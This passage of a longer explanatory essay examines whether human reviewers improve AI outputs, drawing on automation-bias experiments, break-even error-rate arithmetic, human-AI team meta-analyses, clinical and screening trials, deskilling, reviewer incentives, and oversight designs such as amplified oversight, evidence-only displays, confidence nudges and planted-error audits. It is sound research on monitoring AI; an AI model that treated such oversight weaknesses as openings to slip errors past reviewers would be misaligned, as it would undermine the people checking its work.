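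Following the AI also made its mistake harder to discover. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so learned almost nothing about how often such patients recovered without the drug. The doctors could still have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate.

The AI's classification explains only the difference of about 20 points between the two ratings in the second experiment. People often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, which would help to explain why both ratings were so far above zero. Vinas and colleagues recruited the doctors through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors. Because the disease was invented, the doctors could not use their medical knowledge to question the classification.

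### Would a colleague's mistake do as much damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, a doctor who accepts a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis might also have accepted it from a colleague, and calling the doctor's error automation bias wrongly suggests that the machine is the cause.

In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. But wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate under either label, so the radiologists' suspicion of AI did not prevent wrong advice from misleading them.

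*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes another experiment that varied the label, in which physicians rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. All the advice was correct, so the experiment did not test whether physicians notice errors.

The other evidence mostly fits the objection. Teachers deferred more to harsh marks when they came from AI, but only by 0.2 or 0.3 points, much less than the 1.4 points by which their marks were wrong when a colleague made the suggestion. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification that they did not explicitly attribute to AI. The harsh marks are still an exception, because the same mark on the same work influenced teachers more when they thought a machine had produced it.

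Most of the experiments could not have settled the question, because they lacked one or both of the necessary comparisons.

| Experiment | Compares with people who had no advice | Compares with the same advice from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Goulas and colleagues | No | Yes |
| *Do as AI say* | No | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | No | No |
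| Dratsch and colleagues | No | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | No |

A better experiment would randomly assign radiologists to read X-rays with no advice, with wrong advice attributed to a colleague, or with the same wrong advice attributed to an AI. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the wrong advice reduces accuracy, and comparing the last two would show how much attributing it to an AI changes that effect. The researchers would also have to describe the colleague and the AI as equally accurate. Otherwise, the radiologists might follow the AI more often simply because they had good reason to think it was better.

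That last possibility matters for the heart-sound experiment. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a system that she believes is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the system is the one that is right is

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.20}{0.96 \times 0.20 + 0.04 \times 0.80} \approx 0.86.$$

A participant who disagreed with the system would be sensible to give way, given what the researchers had told her. But she should also notice how often she disagrees. She will disagree on two or three sounds in ten while the system is right 90% of the time, and on about eight in ten once it is always wrong. Participants who judged first had this evidence, which made it much less reasonable to keep trusting the system. Even when asked, only a third of them reported that it had become less reliable.

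People in these experiments often failed to catch wrong outputs, which is the reviewer's job. It makes little difference to a patient whether the doctor would also have believed a colleague. The objection matters more for what an organisation does next. If people follow wrong advice from any source, warning them about machines will help less than giving them independent information to check the advice against, as HMRC's payroll check did. Whether such remedies work in trials is a separate question. Software may also do more harm than a colleague, even if each piece of bad advice is equally persuasive, because it repeats its mistakes.

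### What a short test leaves out

These catch rates depend heavily on the people and the task, so none of them can be applied directly to a hospital or a benefits office. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and mostly trusted themselves.

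The tests also include far too many planted errors. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases for the radiologists in Dratsch's study, in three of six for half the doctors in Qazi's, and in every case for the Greek teachers. Mistakes at that rate probably make people more alert than they would be at work.

The cases can be unrealistic too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied how radiologists respond to an artificially high rate of cancer by giving them mammograms in which half of the women had it. In the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists using AI found cancer in about six women per 1,000. Expecting cancer in every second image rather than a few times a week changes the reader's task.

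Other features of the experiments probably make people look worse at noticing errors than they are. No real patient suffers if a participant is careless. Participants judging heart sounds could not examine the patient or look at other test results, and a teacher at school, unlike a participant, would know the student. The Greek survey took a median of seven minutes, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. A clerk who must answer for a refusal may be more careful.

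On the other hand, a session of an hour or so cannot reproduce a long shift, a backlog or months of reliance on a tool that is nearly always right. It also gives people no time to learn how a particular tool behaves. A radiologist who has used the same software for a year may know which harmless shadows it tends to mark and dismiss them without much thought. She may also have learned to stop looking where it marks nothing.

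## Whether a person still adds anything as the machine improves

In experiments with planted errors, researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, but developers are working to make it wrong less often. A reviewer who catches half of all errors is very useful when the tool makes a hundred a week and hardly useful when it makes one. In either case, the reviewer can also change correct answers to wrong ones.

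### The break-even error rate

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. As a share of all cases, the errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f.$$

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which is the condition that the amplification view has to meet:

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f.$$

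Solving for *e* gives the error rate below which review does more harm than good:

$$e^{*} = \frac{f}{d+f}.$$

For a reviewer who catches half of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs, the break-even error rate is about 3.8%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases as the machine improves and this reviewer stays the same.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors after review | False override rate above which review does harm |
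|---|---|---|
| 200 | 116 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 68 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 44 | 2.6% |
| 10 | about 25 | 0.5% |
| 1 | about 20 | 0.05% |

When the machine makes 100 errors, the reviewer corrects 50 and adds 18. When it makes 10, the reviewer corrects 5 and adds about 20. Beyond that point, improving the machine does little to help the people affected, because the reviewer causes most of the errors.

These figures are illustrative and assume that the reviewer checks every case, that all errors are equally bad, and that *d* and *f* stay the same as the machine improves. The last assumption is the least realistic, since a sensible reviewer who knows the machine is nearly always right will override it less often. But overriding less often also tends to lower the catch rate, and the break-even point depends only on the ratio between the two rates. A reviewer who halves both still breaks even at 3.8%.

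In theory, a reviewer who overrode the machine only when the evidence justified it would do at least as well as the machine alone, because they could accept every other output. Whether reviewers make the results worse as the machine improves depends on how well they choose which outputs to override.

### Teams that beat people but not the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different kinds of task, it expressed each result in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

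The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat the people by 0.46 when they were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are relevant to human review.

Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study, classifying bird pictures and detecting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People classified 81% of the bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI. That was still four percentage points below the AI alone, so they must have replaced at least 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

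The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. Comparing teams with whichever of the person or the machine scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the teams, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. To update the findings for generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in these the teams did worse, by 0.35, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

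The pattern held even though almost all the studies and technology had changed. But the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The researchers themselves also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### The same pattern among doctors

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 medical studies of people working with AI and classed the findings of 121 as positive. A positive finding usually meant that clinicians did better with AI than without it. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself.

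If a doctor has to be present anyway, for example to perform a colonoscopy, the useful comparison is between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it. Testing whether the doctor's review improves on the AI requires comparing the two together with the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies made this comparison. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the review found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Strong and colleagues describe the same review as finding that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams seldom get the full benefit of combining the two.

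Evidence on doctors who use language models is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the ten qualifying studies found in a search up to June 2025. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that allowed their results to be combined. The combined estimate favoured doctors with AI, but was compatible with anything from a near-total loss of accuracy to a 30-fold gain. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI did not always outperform it.

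*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed up to ten difficult written cases. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis in their top three 37% of the time. Doctors who answered first and then saw suggestions from GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, reached 58%, but GPT-5 alone reached 77%.

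The doctors lost most of this potential gain by rejecting good advice. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor adopted the suggestion in only 85 of these cases and still gave a wrong answer in the other 93. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Many experiments with planted errors show people following bad advice, but here people more often failed to follow good advice. When a machine is accurate, rejecting its good advice can do more damage than following its bad advice, because it gives much more good advice than bad.

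The participants were unpaid volunteers working on tidy written cases, which are easier for a language model than a real patient's scattered records. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons. The models did so less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians were experienced. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial closer to ordinary practice, in which physicians with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

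### Machines that beat doctors in tests without teams

Microsoft compared its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator with physicians on 56 difficult cases. According to Medical Economics, the system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians, at 19% lower cost per case. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or internet access, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

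This comparison tested physicians and the system separately, so it gives no catch rate or false override rate for a physician who reviews the system's diagnosis. In an invented example, a system is right in 80% of cases, a physician is right in 50%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the system would get 200 wrong, and the physician would get 100 of those right. But the physician would also get 400 wrong of the 800 that the system got right. Accuracy would fall to 50% if the physician always insisted on their own diagnosis, and rise to 90% if they overrode the system only when it was wrong and they were right. So a physician who is much less accurate than the system can still improve its results, but only if they are good at recognising when it is wrong.

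Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors are pessimistic about finding such reviewers. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They think AI could be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030. They also mention chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers.

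Chess is an imperfect comparison because a program can see the whole board, whereas a patient may leave out an important symptom. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that AI cannot yet perform many of the physical procedures medical care depends on. Two of its authors have financial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

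Evidence also suggests that people and AI can do better together when they make different mistakes. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups combining human professionals and AI systems gave the best diagnoses, because one often got right what the other got wrong. This study also used written cases. The result shows that people can have something to add, but not that reviewers will add it, because asking one tired doctor to approve a diagnosis already on the screen is a different task from combining several separate diagnoses.

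### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good tool

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how people combine an AI's judgement with their own by asking 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

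The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these two effects cancelled out.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

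Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI, which has reacted to the same shadow, puts it at 40%. If the AI's estimate reflects only what she has already considered, she should stay at 30%. But 40% is well above the usual 10%, so she may take it as fresh evidence of disease. If she gave it full weight as independent evidence, she would raise her estimate to 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for the typical radiologist, she would end up at about 43%. She would be giving the AI less weight than independent evidence would deserve, but she would still move too far because she would be counting the shadow twice.

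A confident negative result causes less trouble. If the AI's predicted probability is close to zero, the radiologist should usually lower her estimate, and even a small reduction moves it in the right direction.

This is awkward for human review because an organisation would most naturally send uncertain cases to a person. The researchers calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Given radiologists' mistakes, the best policy rarely showed them the prediction. A hospital could still send a difficult X-ray to a radiologist, but it would often do better not to show her the AI's uncertain prediction.

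Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had no access to, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the expert standard. This supports the amplification view's claim that people can use information the machine lacks. It is less clear how long this advantage will last, since developers could also build systems that read the history.

In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring describes a related experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode the AI when it was 95% confident, and on such statements they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. If the AI's 95% confidence is justified, it gives 19 correct answers for every error, so a fact-checker improves accuracy only by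 correcting errors at more than 19 times the rate at which they overturn correct answers.

The radiology experiment used an image classifier from 2019, so its results don't show how well radiologists would work with a current model. A more accurate model might be uncertain less often, but a radiologist could still treat its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence when both rely on the same shadow in the image.

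### A screening trial that divided the work

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI assessed the risk first, then one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

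Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this could easily be due to chance. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload.

This is a considerable success for AI-supported screening, but the radiologists worked under very different conditions from a clerk approving a stream of finished decisions. The AI sorted the examinations so that the second radiologist's time went to the women most likely to have cancer, and at least one radiologist personally read the images from every examination.

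A version of the earlier arithmetic illustrates why sorting helps. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and eight of them are among 100 cases that it marks as doubtful. The reviewer who catches half the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs would raise the total to about 25 by checking everything. Checking only the doubtful cases would correct four errors and add about two, leaving about eight. Review helps here because the machine is wrong in 8% of the doubtful cases, compared with 1% of all cases.

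Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2026 meta-analysis. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two performed better alone. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

The Swedish trial compared two complete methods of screening and had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Suppose radiologists accepted every cancer the AI found. If the AI alone would have found 60% of the cancers, the radiologists must have caught about half of those it missed to reach the trial's 80.5%. If it would have found 75%, they caught 22% of the misses. If it would have found 80.5%, they caught none. The trial's result is compatible with all three. It is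 even compatible with the smaller experiment in which AI prompts made screening readers worse at finding the cancers the AI had missed, because the prompts may help readers find enough other cancers to more than make up for it.

To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know what the AI and the radiologist would each have decided alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that came closer to this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could refer an examination for joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Researchers can then count the cancers that each reader alone found. But radiologists who cannot see the AI's answer are giving a second opinion, and their catch rate may fall once they can see it.

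### What happens to attention and skill

All of these studies measure people's performance only during the study. A reviewer who spends years with a reliable machine may become less attentive and less skilled, and would then catch a smaller share of the machine's errors even as those errors became rarer.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to take over. She also pointed out that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens. Operators have to take over when the process is behaving unusually, which is when controlling it takes the most skill. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

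The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies this to office work. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The lawyer may still notice a wrong date but no longer notice that an important clause is missing. The article argues that better AI can therefore weaken oversight.

Direct evidence about skill is limited. The best-known example is from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI for some procedures. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI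 and in 22% afterwards.

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The study also measured how well the doctors did without AI. This helps to show whether they could take over from it, but not how many of its errors they would catch while using it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (*From model failure to system harm*, 2026) conclude that the long-term loss of skill remains poorly quantified. They also cite evidence that doctors respond less to an AI's prompts as a series of colonoscopies goes on, so attention can fade much faster than skill.

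An organisation could try paying reviewers to stay consistently attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two business researchers, argue that this becomes more expensive as the machine improves and errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their model, in which reviewers have to make an effort to check outputs that are almost always correct.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. An employer cannot see whether a reviewer really checks a case, so it pays for each case unless an error gets through. Checking properly catches half the errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, checking lowers the reviewer's risk of losing the payment by five percentage points, so the payment must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the payment must be at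 least $200. The reviewer will collect nearly all of this money whether or not they check.

The employer could instead pay a bonus for each error caught, which would cost less because it would seldom be paid. But the employer would then need to know which overrides were right, and reviewers would have a reason to override more often. Professional pride also makes many people work harder than their contract requires, though Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when errors are rare.

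According to Wharton, an employer facing these costs may rationally delay adopting the better AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its reviewers alert. The last choice sounds perverse and would be hard to explain to a patient harmed by one of the extra errors. An AI with predictable weaknesses is more attractive. If staff know that a tool reads handwritten payslips badly, they can concentrate on checking those.

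When a machine makes few errors, a reviewer who approves everything without reading can do less damage than an active one. If the machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, the inattentive reviewer leaves all ten. The active reviewer described earlier, who catches half the errors but spoils 2% of the correct outputs, leaves about 25. But with the inattentive reviewer, the organisation is paying for a check that nobody carries out, and it may neglect other safeguards because it believes this one works.

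### Rare errors that cost a great deal

The arithmetic so far gives every error equal weight. Supporters of human review can reply that an organisation should care about harm rather than accuracy, just as an airline wouldn't dismiss its pilots for making the average flight slightly less punctual.

Let *L* be the harm from an error that gets through, *M* the harm from a false override, and *k* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile if

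$$e\,d\,L > (1-e)\,f\,M + k.$$

Suppose a benefits office asks a clerk to check 1,000 refusals proposed by a tool, of which ten are wrong. If the clerk catches half of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones, five families are saved from a wrong refusal and about 20 claims are approved that the office should have refused. The check lowers accuracy, but it also lowers total harm if a wrong refusal does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong payment, before counting the clerk's time. Many people would accept that trade, since a family without its benefit may be unable to pay the rent.

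But if each check takes ten minutes, the office spends about 33 hours for each family it saves. If the tool improves until only one refusal in 1,000 is wrong, that rises to 333 hours. A wrong refusal would then have to be about 40 times as harmful as a wrong payment for the overrides alone to do more good than harm. The office might help more families by spending those hours on appeals, provided that wrongly refused families do appeal.

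Agarwal and colleagues build the same trade-off into their policy for dividing cases between radiologists and AI, weighing diagnostic errors against the cost of the radiologist's time. The best division depends on how much a hospital would spend to avoid one missed diagnosis, which no experiment can determine. Two hospitals with the same AI and equally good radiologists could reasonably choose different amounts of review because they place different values on avoiding a missed diagnosis.

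The reply is strongest when a false override does very little harm. If an AI agent asks permission to delete a live database, refusing a legitimate request may waste an hour, while approving a mistaken one may destroy a company's records. Suppose losing the records is 10,000 times as harmful as the delay. The same reviewer would reduce expected harm even if only one request in 250,000 were mistaken, again not counting the reviewer's time.

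But a reviewer who handles 100 such requests every working day would see a mistaken one only about once every 11 years. The reviewer would probably not still catch half of them, and the employer could not measure the catch rate from ordinary work. To measure it, the employer would have to plant mistaken requests among the real ones. Otherwise, it would have to stop relying on the reviewer and make the deletion reversible.

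## Whether better design makes human review work

A reviewer who meets a mistaken deletion request once every 11 years will probably miss it, mostly because of the job itself. The task may also explain why many people missed planted errors in experiments. They typically received a finished answer, had little to check it against and gained little by disagreeing. If better screens, information or working arrangements would fix this, the amplification view is right and organisations should pay for the redesign. If people can't do the task under any arrangement, supporters of the other two views can reasonably argue that the money should go to incident response, or to deciding whether to use the system at all.

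Gaube and colleagues say that effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. A designer can try to change all three.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. In the ordinary versions, participants saw the suggestion at once. In the forcing versions, they had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or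 answer on their own first and revise their answer after seeing it.

When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Forcing raised this to 27%, whichever version participants used, but people with no AI picked correctly 49% of the time.

Across all the meals, forcing made no real difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages. If these rough figures held for a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Participants also found the forcing versions more complex, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them.

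Later results are less encouraging. Making their own judgement first did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only if people have evidence to check the AI against. The rice or bread was visible on the plate, but a doctor who disagreed with the AI about a murmur had no other test result to consult. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. This suggests making the AI's answers easier to check, as well as making people think harder.

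### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure of

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a more ambitious aim, which they call *amplified oversight*. They want to use AI to help people oversee AI, even when the AI is better at the task than they are. For example, an AI assistant could point out flaws to a reviewer. Or people and AI could judge separately, and the organisation could use whichever judgement was more likely to be right in each case.

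In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on fact-checking. They collected 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the right answer. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

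The researchers ran this fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers, which left about 33. The majority answer became the AI's verdict, and the share of answers that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62, and otherwise people decided. With 33 valid answers, at least 21 had to agree for the AI's verdict to stand.

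The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Individual online workers without special training in fact-checking were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority view of the five or so people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6% or 84.7% (the paper gives both figures), still below the AI. But on the 280 sentences that the rule sent to people, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

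If *s* is the share of cases that go to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those cases, the gain in overall accuracy is

$$s(h-a) = 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Combining people and AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. People's accuracy on the cases left to the AI does not affect this result, so the AI's confidence only has to identify enough cases in which people are more accurate.

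The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. It also required several people per sentence, and few benefits offices could have five clerks vote on each doubtful claim.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then gave each of nine groups of raters a different kind of help with the doubtful sentences, while a tenth group worked without any. The table compares the tenth group with two of the others.

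| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow them whether the AI was right or wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, leaving a small overall improvement that was not statistically significant. Adding the AI's confidence did not solve the problem. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The AI had saved them some searching, but they had to reach their own conclusions. This fits the earlier finding by Agarwal and colleagues that hospitals would often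 do better if they did not show radiologists an AI's uncertain predictions.

Jain and colleagues had warned everyone who received help that the information could be misleading, but the warning did not prevent overreliance. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on the AI too much.

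Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. This debate format prevented overreliance but did not improve accuracy (64.9%). It may deserve a better test, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had to read at least twice as much text as with any other kind of help.

The case for showing evidence alone is weaker than it appears in the table. It was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong. The researchers later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, and showing evidence no longer helped significantly. These raters judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly without help, but only 70.0% when shown everything, including the verdict and confidence.

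Practice may also account for much of the gain in the paper's best result. When the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with the majority view of people who had seen the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided people. But many of those who saw the evidence could have taken part in the earlier experiments, and individually they judged 75.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, hardly more than the practised raters who later worked without help. The case for hiding the verdict is stronger than the case for showing the quotations, because displays that included the verdict caused overreliance in the first round and the fullest one did harm in the second.

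### A traffic light for doctors

Another option is to tell reviewers which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

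The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw a nudge, a change to the screen meant to influence doctors without restricting their choices. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. It also showed a traffic light for each case, based on three language models' confidence in the advice.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate the recommendation, and the system averages their ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

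Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. If the nudge made no difference on the three sound cases, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. The gain is useful, especially since a 20-hour course on AI had not protected the doctors in the team's earlier trial.

It is less clear why the nudge worked. The test scores gave doctors a general reason for caution, while the traffic light gave them, in effect, a second opinion on each case. The trial tested both parts together, so it can't separate their effects. I suspect the second opinion accounted for most of the improvement, because general warnings failed in the DeepMind experiments. If so, a hospital might do even better to withhold advice that gets a red light, or to show only the evidence behind that advice. The trial also had no group without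 AI advice, so even the doctors who saw the nudge might have scored as well or better without the AI.

### Planted errors and airport bags

Planting known errors is one way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports have used a similar method, called *threat image projection*, for years. Their software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the security officer notices it, and immediately tells the officer the result.

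Threat image projection is meant to give officers more threats to find, regular feedback, and a measured score, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Having more threats to find matters because people become worse at finding things that are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when these appeared in 2% of images than when they appeared in 50%.

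The best evidence that the scores measure something useful comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at one European airport had seen over four years, with software adding threats to 2.9% of bags. They compared officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Officers who scored higher on planted images were also more likely to find the real items.

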